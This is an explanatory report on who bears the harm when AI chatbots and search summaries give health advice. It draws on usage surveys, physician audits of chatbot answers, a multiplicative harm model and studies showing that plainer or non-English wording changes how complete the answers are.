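# Who bears the errors when AI assistants give health advice to whole populations

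## What it means for one group to bear more of the errors

AI health assistants are programs that answer the public's questions about symptoms, medicines and treatments in ordinary language. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, dedicated health products such as ChatGPT Health, and the summaries that Google and other search engines now place above their lists of links. Nearly all of them use large language models, which learn to produce fluent prose from huge collections of text. About a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

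Some of the health advice AI assistants give is wrong, and some is accurate but leaves out something important. DeVerna and colleagues argue that people who struggle with the language, with health information or with getting care encounter this advice more than most people do, and that it serves them worse. Either claim could be true without the other. A group might get poor answers but hardly use assistants. Another might get excellent answers but rely on them completely and have nobody to turn to when one is wrong.

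### Three disadvantages and how far they overlap

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. It depends partly on the person and partly on the situation. WHO's *Health literacy* (2025) notes that people who read well and are comfortable with numbers can still struggle when they are frightened by a diagnosis or have to weigh risks under stress.

Researchers measure health literacy in several ways that do not agree very well. The Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine has people read medical words aloud, and the Newest Vital Sign has them answer six questions about a piece of health information. On the Newest Vital Sign, a score of 0 or 1 suggests a high likelihood of limited literacy, 2 or 3 a risk of it, and 4 to 6 adequate literacy. Other surveys ask people how hard they find various tasks. One screener consists of a single question: "How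 confident are you filling out medical forms by yourself?" *Demographics, health literacy and health locus of control beliefs of Australian women* classes anyone who answers "somewhat" or lower as at risk. The single question does a fair job of identifying people whose literacy the longer tests rate as inadequate, but a poorer job with borderline cases.

Estimates of how many people have limited health literacy depend heavily on the measure used. The old US National Assessment of Adult Literacy put 36% of the population at basic or below basic health literacy, a figure that *Health literacy*, a paper on college students, still cites. A questionnaire in eight European countries put almost half of people in the limited category, with a range from 29% to 62% by country, according to *Health literacy in Europe*. There is no gold standard measure, according to the OECD's *Empowering through health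 literacy* (2023). The OECD chapter also reports a self-report survey in 15 countries, in which only 8% of respondents said they would find it hard to act on advice from their doctor or pharmacist, while 44% said the same of judging the advantages and disadvantages of different treatments. An AI assistant's answer takes the form of advice, which people find easy to follow, but nobody has checked that it suits the particular patient, so the reader has to judge it.

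Limited language proficiency means difficulty reading, writing or speaking the main language of the local health system. The US government counts people whose primary language is not English and who have a limited ability to read, write, speak or understand it. The census records this as speaking English less than "very well". KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) puts the number at 27.3 million, or 9% of those aged five and over, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) also puts it above 27 million. Many of these people are highly literate in another language. In KFF's *Language Barriers in Health Care*, 34% of adults with limited English said that difficulty with the language had made it hard to fill out a provider's forms. An engineer who reads only Vietnamese could therefore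 fail the literacy screener's question about medical forms solely because of limited English.

Access to clinicians means whether a person can reach and afford a doctor, nurse or pharmacist in time. Surveys measure this indirectly. In 2024, 90.3% of US adults had a usual source of care, according to CDC's *Source of Usual Health Care for Adults Age 18 and Older*. In 2025, an estimated 6.0% went without needed medical care because of cost, according to CDC's *Early Release of Selected Estimates*. A Federal Reserve survey put the figure at 26% for the same year, largely because it counted dental care, which 18% skipped. USAFacts' *How many people skip medical treatment due to healthcare costs?* reports that 38% of people with family incomes under $25,000 skipped some treatment, compared with 13% of those with incomes above $100,000. None of these surveys measures whether someone can reach a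 nurse on a Sunday night, which matters more to whether a bad answer gets corrected.

The three conditions tend to occur in the same people, though less consistently than the phrase "vulnerable groups" suggests. In a 2007 survey of 48,427 California adults, 44.9% of those with limited English reported low health literacy, compared with 13.8% of English speakers, according to *Low Health Literacy, Limited English Proficiency, and Health Status in Asians, Latinos* (2012). Among those with limited English, the share ranged from 18.8% of white respondents to 68.3% of Chinese respondents. *The Relationship Between Refugee Health Status and Language, Literacy, and Time Spent* reports a correlation of 0.77 between English proficiency and health literacy in a much smaller sample, but refugees are an unusual population, and a health literacy test in English partly measures English proficiency.

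Adults with limited English also tend to have less access to health care. KFF found that 33% of them had no health insurance, compared with 7% of adults proficient in English, and that 74% had a usual source of care outside the emergency room, compared with 88%. *Differences in Telemedicine, Emergency Department, and Hospital Utilization Among Nonelderly Adults* reports that, in a national survey from 2020 and 2021, adults under 65 with limited English were also more likely to lack both a high school diploma and a usual place of care. The coverage gap depends on more than language, and it is smaller in California, where 60% of adults with limited English have public insurance. In 2021–22, 17% of them were uninsured, compared with 6% of other adults in the state, according to the California Health Care Foundation (2024).

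More than half of the Californians with limited English did not report low health literacy, and about three quarters of adults with limited English nationally have somewhere to go for care. If California's 2007 rates held in a country where 9% of people have limited English, roughly three in four people with low health literacy would be proficient English speakers. A study that uses language as a stand-in for literacy would therefore miss most people with low health literacy.

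### What counts as an error

A consequential error is a false statement or omission that could lead to harm if the person relied on the answer, so a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin does not count.

False statements are the easiest kind of error to recognise. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that told a mother with herpes she could express milk from the affected breast and feed it to her baby. Doing so can give the baby an infection that is often fatal. Several chatbots in the study suggested giving water to babies too young to drink it safely.

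Omissions are harder to see, because every sentence in the answer may be true. An answer about a child's fever can be sensible but never mention that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Sometimes the omission is a question the assistant should have asked. For example, bleeding in pregnancy means different things at six weeks and at thirty-six weeks. All four chatbots that Draelos and colleagues tested handled a question about such bleeding badly.

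Triage is deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the condition needs, as when GPT-4o reassured a user that certain sensations of heartburn were unlikely to come from the heart. Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the condition needs. It can also cause harm, although it looks safer. Someone with good insurance and a car may lose only an evening, but someone without insurance may get a bill they cannot pay and hesitate to seek care the next time, when they do need it urgently.

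One answer can fall under more than one of these labels. Omissions and false statements are faults in the text, while under-triage and over-triage describe the level of care the text leads the reader to seek. Llama, Meta's model, listed diet, stress, travel and infection as reasons for a sudden change in bowel habits but left out cancer. That omission could also act as under-triage, so adding the totals for the two labels would count the answer twice.

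### What audits have found

The study by Draelos and colleagues is the most informative of the recent audits about ordinary questions. They put 222 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", to each of four chatbots with no further instructions: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 (nearly all of it version 3.1). They call this red-teaming, but they did not design the prompts to provoke mistakes. They collected almost all of the 888 answers between September and December 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer then judged whether it met the standard of a board-certified doctor replying in writing.

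Between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of answers fell below that standard. Between 5.0% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) were unsafe, meaning that they contained something that could harm a patient who acted on it. Depending on the chatbot, 18% to 22% of answers left out a critical fact, and the most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history. A consequential error can be an omission that the physicians did not tag as unsafe, so the rate of consequential errors for these models probably lay between the unsafe rate and the rate of answers below the standard. That range is wide, and only one physician judged each answer. The chatbots also tended to fail on different questions, with correlations between pairs of only 0.26 to 0.38, so whether a person got a bad answer to a given question depended partly on which chatbot they used.

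A higher figure made headlines in 2026, but it measures something different. It comes from an audit in BMJ Open of 250 answers that Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok gave in February 2025 to questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Half were problematic and 20% highly so, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The researchers chose fields rich in misinformation and wrote prompts designed to push the models towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have overstated how common such answers are. Open-ended prompts accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. This finding deserves more attention than the headline figure because people with a worry tend to ask open-ended questions.

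Companies have since replaced the models in both audits, so the results are better evidence of what kinds of mistake occur than of how often they occur now. Neither audit scored triage separately. A narrower test of newer models, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covers a single wrist injury. Eight of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, with none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer was potentially harmful, which is encouraging, but if the true rate of potentially harmful answers were 6%, a sample of 44 would still contain none about one time in fifteen.

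### From an error to harm

An error on a screen hurts nobody until someone relies on it. The expected harm to a group therefore depends on a chain of steps, and one can write it as a product:

**Per-person harm = share who use assistants × questions per user × share of answers with a consequential error × share of errors acted on × (1 − catch rate) × severity**

The first two factors make up exposure, which is how many people in the group ask assistants about health and how many questions each of them asks in a year. Audits try to measure the third factor, but it has to be measured on the questions this group really asks, in the words it really uses. The fourth factor is what people do after reading an answer. Many ignore it or ask someone else, such as a sister who is a nurse. Acting on an error includes doing nothing when the answer wrongly said that nothing was needed.

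The catch rate is the share of acted-on errors that someone notices and corrects before harm is done. A pharmacist who queries a dose catches an error, and so does a user who rereads the answer and has doubts. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors worked out what had happened, but only after he had been harmed, so the error counts as uncaught in the formula. Severity, the last factor, is the average harm from an uncaught error, measured in any unit, such as days of illness. It tends to be worse for people who are already ill, and in the 2007 California survey 45.1% of people with both limited English and low health literacy reported poor health, against 13.8% of those with neither.

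The product is exact only if each factor is measured on the cases left after the previous step. The share acted on has to be the share of this group's errors that its members act on, and the catch rate has to be measured on those same acted-on errors. If the most dangerous answers are also the most convincing, an average rate of following advice will understate the harm. Multiplying an error rate from an audit of clearly worded questions by an action rate from a survey of graduates produces a figure that doesn't describe any real group.

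Modest gaps on several factors produce a large gap in harm because the factors multiply. For example, a group that is 1.5 times worse off on each of five factors suffers about 7.6 times the harm.

### Two groups with equally good answers

Every number in the table below is invented. Group A has poor access to clinicians and lower health literacy, Group B has neither problem, and the assistants answer both groups equally well.

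| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 million | 90 million |
| Share who use assistants | 30% | 45% |
| Questions per user per year | 50 | 50 |
| Share of answers with a consequential error | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors acted on | 60% | 40% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 75% |
| Severity (days of illness) | 2 | 1 |
| **Per-user harm (days a year)** | **0.6** | **0.1** |
| **Per-person harm (days a year)** | **0.18** | **0.045** |
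| **Share of all harm** | **31%** | **69%** |

Each user in either group receives one consequential error a year. In Group A, that error has a 60% chance of being followed and then a 50% chance of going uncaught, in which case it causes two days of illness. This gives an average of 0.6 days of illness per user per year. The same calculation for Group B gives 0.1 days. An audit of accuracy would correctly find no difference between the groups.

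Per-user harm, which divides a group's harm by the number of its members who use assistants, is six times as high in Group A as in Group B. This measure suits someone deciding what warnings to show users, or whether to recommend an assistant to a patient. Per-person harm, which divides by everyone in the group, is four times as high in Group A. The ratio is lower because a smaller share of Group A uses assistants. A health department comparing communities would want this measure. Group B, the well-served majority, still suffers 69% of all the harm because it is nine times as large. The harm in this example therefore falls mostly on Group B, if "mostly" means more than half of the total.

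The measures can rank the groups in opposite orders. If only 5% of Group A used assistants, its per-user harm would still be six times Group B's, but its per-person harm would drop to 0.03 days, below Group B's 0.045. Its share of all harm would drop to about 7%, less than its 10% share of the population. A group's share of harm exceeds its share of the population exactly when its per-person harm is above the average. Such low use would not be good news in itself, because the formula counts only harm from errors and leaves out any help the other answers gave.

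If a better model halved the error rate for everyone, Group A would gain more in absolute terms, 0.09 days per person compared with about 0.02 for Group B, but its harm per person would still be four times Group B's. Reducing that ratio would require changing the other factors or improving the assistant more for Group A than for Group B.

### Rare errors in large numbers

Draelos and colleagues estimate that 43 million Americans ask chatbots medical questions at least once a month. If each asks only one question a month, even the lowest rate of unsafe answers in the study, 5%, would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month.

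Suppose models improve so much that a certain dangerous error appears in only one answer in 10,000. Forty-three million questions a month would still produce 4,300 such answers, or about 52,000 a year. If everyone behaved like the invented Group B, in which 40% of people act on the error and someone catches three quarters of those cases, 430 people a month would be harmed. At Group A's rates, 1,290 people a month would be harmed.

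An audit of ordinary size is very unlikely to detect this error. If a chatbot makes it once in 10,000 answers, asking 222 questions gives about a 2% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor would need some 30,000 answers for a 95% chance, and that many again for each group whose risk they wanted to know.

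## Who asks assistants about health, and what they ask

People have to be exposed to an assistant's errors before those errors can harm them. According to the most recent Pew figures, Americans with less education or less money are less exposed, which would give them some protection.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted between June 22 and 28, 2026. It counts people as health users if they have ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight listed reasons, such as finding out what is causing symptoms or understanding lab results. Health users made up 34% of all adults, 44% of those with a four-year degree and 23% of those with a high school education or less. The split by income was similar, at 48% in the upper tier and 28% in the lower.

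Disadvantaged groups do not always use assistants less, though. In the same survey, 39% of Hispanic adults used them for health questions, compared with 29% of White adults.

### How much depends on the question

Pew found a smaller education gap when it asked a different question. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, asked 5,111 adults in October 2025 how often they got health information from AI chatbots. Of these, 22% answered "sometimes" or more often. The share was 19% among people with a high school education or less, 23% among those whose highest degree was a bachelor's, and 29% among those with a postgraduate degree. Including people who answered "rarely", the total was 40%, higher than the 34% Pew found eight months later. Use is very unlikely to have fallen in that time, so the difference probably comes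 from the wording. Someone who once read a chatbot's answer about vitamins might answer "rarely" to the October question but recognise none of the eight reasons listed in the later one.

A poll of 2,480 adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten across income and education groups, but KFF also describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, so there is probably a small gap between groups.

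People without health insurance may use assistants more than insured people do. In Pew's October survey, 32% of uninsured adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 21% of insured adults, and the difference held after Pasquini and colleagues accounted for age, income and other factors. An earlier KFF (2026) poll of 1,343 adults in February and March found no difference by insurance or ethnicity in the use of AI for physical health over the past year. But 30% of uninsured adults had used it for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Mental health use was also higher among Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) than among White adults (12%). According to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 40% of uninsured adults and 31% of insured adults had used AI for physical or mental health.

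KFF found no difference between insured and uninsured adults for physical health, but this is weak evidence against Pew's finding. If about a tenth of adults lack insurance, a poll of 1,343 people includes only about 130 of them, and a sample that small can easily miss a gap of ten points. The mental health gap is large enough to show up anyway, but age may explain part of it. Adults under 30 use AI for mental health the most, and KFF notes that younger adults are also more likely to be uninsured.

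### The Australian survey

The published results of these Pew and KFF surveys do not break down use by health literacy. The best evidence on that is an older survey from Australia. In *Use of ChatGPT to obtain health information in Australia, 2024*, Ayre, Cvejic and McCaffery (2025) surveyed 2,034 adults in June 2024 through a randomly recruited panel that includes people without internet access. They measured health literacy with the single question about filling out medical forms, and asked how often people had used ChatGPT for health questions in the previous six months.

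In the sample, 9.9% of adults had asked ChatGPT about health. People with limited health literacy made up 10.9% of the sample but 18.4% of the health users. About 17% of them had asked, compared with 9% of everyone else. People who spoke a language other than English at home were also about twice as likely to have asked as those who spoke English at home.

Ayre and colleagues classed four kinds of question as higher risk because people would normally need a clinician to answer them: what symptoms mean, what to do about a specific problem, whether to see a doctor, and how to read test results. Of the 187 users, 115 had asked at least one. The share was 76% (41 of 54) among people born in mainly non-English-speaking countries and 55% (65 of 119) among people born in Australia. This gives an odds ratio of 2.62, which sounds larger than the difference in shares. Its 95% confidence interval runs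 from 1.27 to 5.39, so the true difference could be slight or very large. Together, the two findings imply that roughly 12% of all adults born in mainly non-English-speaking countries had asked ChatGPT a higher-risk question, compared with about 5% of those born in Australia.

Users with limited health literacy were no more likely than other users to ask higher-risk questions. Only 33 users in the survey had limited health literacy, so it could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

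There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. At the time of the survey, 15% of Australian adults had not heard of ChatGPT, and early users may differ from current ones. Ayre and colleagues compared people on one characteristic at a time, so some of the difference by language or birthplace could reflect age. Speaking Greek or Mandarin at home is a poor proxy for limited English, since many people who speak these languages at home also speak English well. The researchers acknowledge that their list of higher-risk questions is debatable. They classed questions about a medicine's side effects and interactions as lower-risk, although a wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

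A repeat of the survey would resolve much of the uncertainty, but nobody seems to have published one. *AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026) draws on a national survey from late 2025, but that survey covers generative AI in general.

### How both pictures could be right

The American and Australian findings need not conflict, because low education and low health literacy are different things. *Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 574 Americans aged 50 and over, and found that use was more common among people with more education and among people with lower health literacy. After adjustment for the other characteristics, people with graduate degrees had 2.57 times the odds of using ChatGPT for medical information compared with people with a high school education or less. People with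 inadequate health literacy had 2.36 times the odds of those with adequate literacy.

One plausible explanation is that education makes people more likely to have come across the tool, often through work, while difficulty with health information gives them more reason to use it. In InSight+ (2025), the Australian researchers suggest something close to the second point, that ChatGPT may be helping people who find traditional health information hard to engage with. The American sample fits this explanation, but it may be unusually favourable to it. Its members take surveys online for pay, and 93% of them use the internet more than once a day, so unfamiliarity with technology probably held few of them back.

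The Australian data also contain an education gap, but the published odds ratios don't show it because they exclude everyone who had never heard of ChatGPT, a group in which people without degrees were heavily overrepresented. With them included, about 13% of people with a university degree had asked ChatGPT about health, compared with 8% of people who had finished their education at Year 12 or earlier. A larger Australian survey of AI use for any purpose found the same pattern by education and language. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of people with a bachelor's degree had recently used generative AI, compared with 21% of people who had not completed high school. It also reports that 58% of people who spoke another language at home had used it, compared with 41% of those who spoke only English.

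If less educated people use assistants less for health because they are unfamiliar with them, the education gap should narrow as assistants become common. KFF's May poll fits that, though one poll with a different question can't establish a trend. Among the Australians who had heard of ChatGPT but not yet used it for health, 29% of those with Year 12 education or less would consider asking it a higher-risk question in the next six months, compared with 19% of those with postgraduate degrees. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would consider, but new users may well include more people with less education and ask more higher-risk questions.

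There is less evidence from outside the United States and Australia. *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports an online survey of 403 Saudi adults who already used generative AI for health. Younger people and people with higher incomes were more likely to use it frequently. Because the survey included only users, it can't show which groups are more likely to use assistants at all.

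### What people ask

Many of the questions concern decisions where an error would matter most. In Pew's June survey, 25% of all adults had used a chatbot to find out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That 15% represents 44% of the adults who had used a chatbot for health. KFF similarly found that 16% of adults had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem.

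These are triage questions, and a wrong answer can keep a sick person at home. Only 12% of the Australian users had asked such a question in 2024. The surveys differ too much in country, period and wording to show a real increase, but a count of harm based on the Australian mix of questions would probably understate today's triage errors.

The mix of uses is different for mental health. In the KFF poll, 11% of adults had used AI for advice on coping, 9% to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion, and 7% to help decide whether to seek professional care. Auditing single questions and answers would reveal little about errors in companion-like use, where a harmful pattern may build up over a long conversation. Uninsured adults use AI for mental health about twice as often as insured adults, so such an audit would also miss more of uninsured people's use.

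The surveys mostly do not break down questions by group. Pew publishes the eight reasons for all adults combined and the education gap for all health users combined. The published figures therefore cannot show whether, for example, people with degrees mainly ask for explanations of what a doctor has already said while people without degrees ask whether to see a doctor at all. The Australian result on birthplace comes closest to such a breakdown, but it is based on 54 people.

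### The break-even point

How much protection does lower use provide? Per-person harm is the share of a group that uses assistants multiplied by the harm per user. With use at 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with a high school education or less, the less educated group suffers more harm per person only if

**harm per user (high school or less) ÷ harm per user (college graduates) > 44 ÷ 23 ≈ 1.9**

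Below that ratio, lower use more than offsets the greater danger to each user. Given Pew's margins of error, the break-even ratio could be between about 1.6 and 2.2. The choice of survey affects the ratio more than sampling error does.

| Survey and measure of use | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, ever used for health | College graduates, 44% | High school or less, 23% | 1.9 |
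| Pew Research Center, June 2026, ever used for health | Upper income, 48% | Lower income, 28% | 1.7 |
| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025, at least sometimes | Postgraduates, 29% | High school or less, 19% | 1.5 |
| KFF, May 2026, at least monthly | More educated, about 30% | Less educated, about 30% | about 1 |
| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025, at least sometimes | Insured, 21% | Uninsured, 32% | 0.7 |
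| Ayre and colleagues, June 2024, past six months | Adequate health literacy, 9% | Limited health literacy, 17% | 0.5 |

A ratio below 1 means that the worse-off group suffers more harm per person even if each of its users is somewhat safer than a user in the other group. On the Australian figures, harm per person would be equal in the two groups only if each user with limited health literacy suffered about half as much harm as a user in the other group.

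Modest differences are enough to exceed even the 1.9 threshold. If a group's members are 1.4 times as likely to act on an error and 1.4 times as likely to have nobody catch it, the combined ratio is 1.4 × 1.4, or 1.96. Harm per user also depends on how many questions each user asks, which the share of users does not measure. In Pew's October survey, frequency of use differed little by education. About 17% of users with a high school education or less used chatbots for health often, compared with 18% of users with postgraduate degrees.

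The calculation assumes that harm per user stays the same as use spreads. If the less educated people who use assistants now are more confident than those who start later, the later users may have more trouble, and harm to the group would then rise faster than its use of assistants.

### Messages from "hospital deserts"

OpenAI can count the messages people send to ChatGPT, which pollsters cannot do. According to its January 2026 report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, users in American "hospital deserts" sent more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week over four weeks in late 2025. It defines these as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. OpenAI presents the figure as evidence that ChatGPT is closing gaps in access to care.

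OpenAI's figure of 580,000 health messages a week from hospital deserts can't show that people far from hospitals use ChatGPT more than other people do. For each state, OpenAI gives the number of health messages from deserts and their share of the state's health messages, which ranges from zero in some small states to 4.15% in Wyoming. Dividing the number by the share gives each state's total, and adding up the states puts deserts at a little under half a percent of US health messages. OpenAI says the state counts cover a month, but they add up to about 555,000, while four weeks at 580,000 would come to 2.3 million. One of the two periods is probably mislabelled.

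Half a percent could be high or low, depending on how many people live in these places, and OpenAI doesn't give that number. If 3% of Americans live that far from a hospital, people there send about a seventh as many health messages per head as the country as a whole, but if only 0.2% do, they send more than twice as many. OpenAI says one in five Americans lives in a rural area, but many rural areas have a hospital within half an hour's drive.

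A fair test would compare health messages per adult inside and outside hospital deserts, among people of similar ages, because rural populations are older and older people use chatbots less. It would also count users, since one person can send many messages. It would help to know what share of all messages from the same places are about health. A high share would suggest that distance from a hospital leads people to ask about health in particular, rather than that they use ChatGPT more in general.

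OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours has a similar problem. OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm. If that means weekdays only, clinics are open for 45 of the 168 hours in a week, and 73% of conversations would fall outside those hours if they were spread evenly across the week. People sleep for much of that time, so the finding may still reflect some extra demand in the evenings and at weekends, but less than readers might infer from the headline figure.

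### People who meet AI answers without asking for them

Surveys of chatbot use leave out much of the public's exposure to AI health advice. Google now puts AI summaries above search results in over 100 countries, according to *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, and it receives hundreds of millions of health searches a day, according to *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*. In KFF's poll from early 2026, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, more than twice the 32% who had used AI. Many of that 68% will have read an AI answer without choosing to, and some of them presumably told KFF they did not use AI for health.

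Search summaries could shrink the education gap in exposure. People have to choose to use a chatbot, and usually need some familiarity with it, while a search summary reaches anyone who types "chest pain left arm" into a phone. But the gap may not close completely. Pasquini and colleagues found that education made a bigger difference to the use of health websites such as WebMD than to the use of any other source they asked about, which suggests that less educated people may also search for health information less. To measure exposure to summaries, a survey would have to ask people whether they had read the one at the top of the page, and many would not remember.

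### Who the surveys miss

People with limited English are the hardest group to measure in these surveys. In its first poll, KFF conducted 75 of 1,343 interviews in Spanish, and in its second, 73 of 2,480. Even a perfectly random sample of 75 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A Spanish interview is also only a rough sign of limited English. Pew also interviewed in English and Spanish, but does not publish separate results for people who answered in Spanish.

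Pew's highest figure for any ethnic group is 56%, for Asian adults, but it covers only those who speak English. Applying it to an older person in San Francisco who reads only Chinese would be a mistake. This matters because low health literacy was especially common among Chinese respondents with limited English in the 2007 California survey.

People who find forms difficult may also be missing from the English-speaking samples. Kikuchi and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3% for the June survey, counting everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later dropped out, and 96% of respondents answered online. Pew weights its results to match the population on education, age, internet use and many other traits, which corrects for a shortage of people without degrees. But if the people without degrees who join a survey panel are more comfortable with reading and screens than those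 who don't, weighting can't correct for that. The 23% in the break-even calculation would then probably be too high, and the true ratio would be above 1.9.

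## How wording and stated circumstances change the answer

Draelos and colleagues asked the chatbots each question in only one wording, as most audits do. Such an audit can't show whether someone who asks about a "water pill" gets a worse answer than someone who asks about a "diuretic".

To test for these effects, researchers keep the medical content of a question fixed, change either how it is written or what the writer says about themselves, and compare the same model's answers to both versions. If two messages differ only in that one mentions having no insurance, a consistent difference in the advice must come from that mention. The method needs many pairs, because any small change to a question can change a model's answer unpredictably. It is also hard to rewrite a question without changing its medical content.

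### Plainer questions get slightly thinner answers

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with 60 low-risk questions on topics such as HPV vaccination, caffeine in pregnancy and thyroid nodules. GPT-5.4 rewrote each question in eight versions, covering every combination of English or Chinese, formal or colloquial style, and wording that suggested high or low health literacy. A high-literacy version asks about the HPV vaccine's "mechanism of immune protection", while a low-literacy version asks how the "9-type HPV shot" helps protect the body. Two medically trained members of the team approved all 480 versions. The team then combined each version with three message openings and three framings, and put the resulting 4,320 prompts to five models.

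The main measure is a score from 1 to 5 for how much an answer omits of what the reader needs to judge the situation, such as thresholds, timelines, warning signs and next steps. Simple language alone does not raise the score. An answer moves from 2 to 3 when it replaces a specific fact the reader needed with something vague. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the answers. In a sample of 230 answers, its omission score matched that of human raters 82% of the time and was never more than one point away.

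Low-literacy wording raised the omission score by 0.117 points on average, with increases in all five models. Answers also became slightly less complete and offered fewer concrete next steps. The models almost never refused or padded their answers with disclaimers, and human raters found no factual errors in the 230 sampled answers, so checking only for false statements would not have revealed these problems. Omissions increased with less technical, less structured language, while colloquial style made almost no difference.

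An average of 0.117 could mean that every answer got slightly thinner or that a few got much thinner. For each model, Xu and colleagues compared 2,160 pairs of prompts that differed only in the literacy level of their wording. The answer to the plainer question scored at least one point worse in 17% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model, and at least two points worse in 1% to 3%.

Plainer questions got worse answers from GPT-5.4 on average, but they must also have got better ones quite often. The score worsened in 563 pairs, by at least 616 points in total, but the average rise of 0.158 across all pairs amounts to a net worsening of only about 341 points. The remaining pairs must therefore have improved by about 275 points, which suggests that roughly one plainer question in eight got a fuller answer.

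The missing material varies a lot in importance. In one pair about caffeine in pregnancy, GPT-5.4 left out that low activity of a particular enzyme makes a fetus slow to clear caffeine, an omission that would harm few readers. In another, about choosing foods that raise blood sugar slowly, it left out the cutoff that defines such foods, which someone with diabetes could use. Xu and colleagues say their results do not show clinical harm, and most of these omissions probably would not count as consequential errors.

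Some of the rewrites also seem to change the question. One original question asks about the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, and how to score it. The plainest Chinese version asks how people can tell whether they are always worried and how the score works, without naming the questionnaire. A model that has to guess which questionnaire is meant can't reliably give its scoring rules. Real people often don't know the name, so the rewrite may be realistic, but it gives the model less information.

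### English and Chinese

Language affected the answers more than literacy did, and most models gave more complete answers to Chinese questions. In the table, a higher score means that more is missing from the answer, and a positive difference means that answers to low-literacy or Chinese questions left out more.

| Model | Average omission score | Low minus high literacy | Chinese minus English |
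|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.30 | +0.16 | −0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.32 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.25 | +0.09 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.16 | +0.10 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

The penalty for low literacy was about the same in Chinese and English. The gap between languages differed between two smaller medical models. Llama3-Med42-8B left out essential content in 45% of its Chinese answers and 24% of its English ones, while HuatuoGPT-3-32B did so in 7% and 9%. Because the judging model may grade the two languages differently and the questions were low-risk, the results provide little evidence about triage in any language.

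Xu and colleagues combine the comparisons in a Differential Treatment Index:

**Index = omission score (Chinese, colloquial, low literacy) − omission score (English, formal, high literacy)**

The index is also calculated for language alone and for literacy alone, changing one feature at a time. These separate versions are much more useful because the advantage of Chinese cancels the penalty for low literacy when the two are combined. Adding up the published effects gives a combined index of about −0.01 across the five models. A regulator who saw only that figure would conclude that the models treated everyone alike.

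Other factors had effects as large as that of literacy or larger. Using Llama instead of GPT-5.4 raised the omission score by 0.65, more than five times the literacy effect. Opening an English question by citing an authority, as in "According to ADA guidelines", raised it by 0.116, even though someone who cites the American Diabetes Association presumably has adequate health literacy.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

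If plain wording made models misunderstand the medicine, their accuracy on exam questions should drop. *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. GPT-5.5 rewrote the questions in the style of a person with low literacy, an everyday user and an educated user, and GPT-5.4-mini answered them. A fourth version, the "prompt engineer", kept the original question and added instructions to reason systematically.

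Accuracy was 82.4% for low-literacy wording, 82.7% for everyday wording, 82.9% for educated wording and 83.4% for prompt-engineer wording. The original questions scored 82.6%. Of ten comparisons between versions, only low-literacy against prompt-engineer wording was statistically significant, with a gap of 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). One result this marginal would not be surprising among ten comparisons even if wording made no difference. The prompt-engineer version also added reasoning instructions, which most educated people don't write. The gap between low-literacy and educated wording was half a point, and the data are compatible with no gap.

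Jin and colleagues summarise the spread in a Prompt Equity Score:

**Prompt Equity Score = 1 − (standard deviation of accuracy across versions ÷ average accuracy)**

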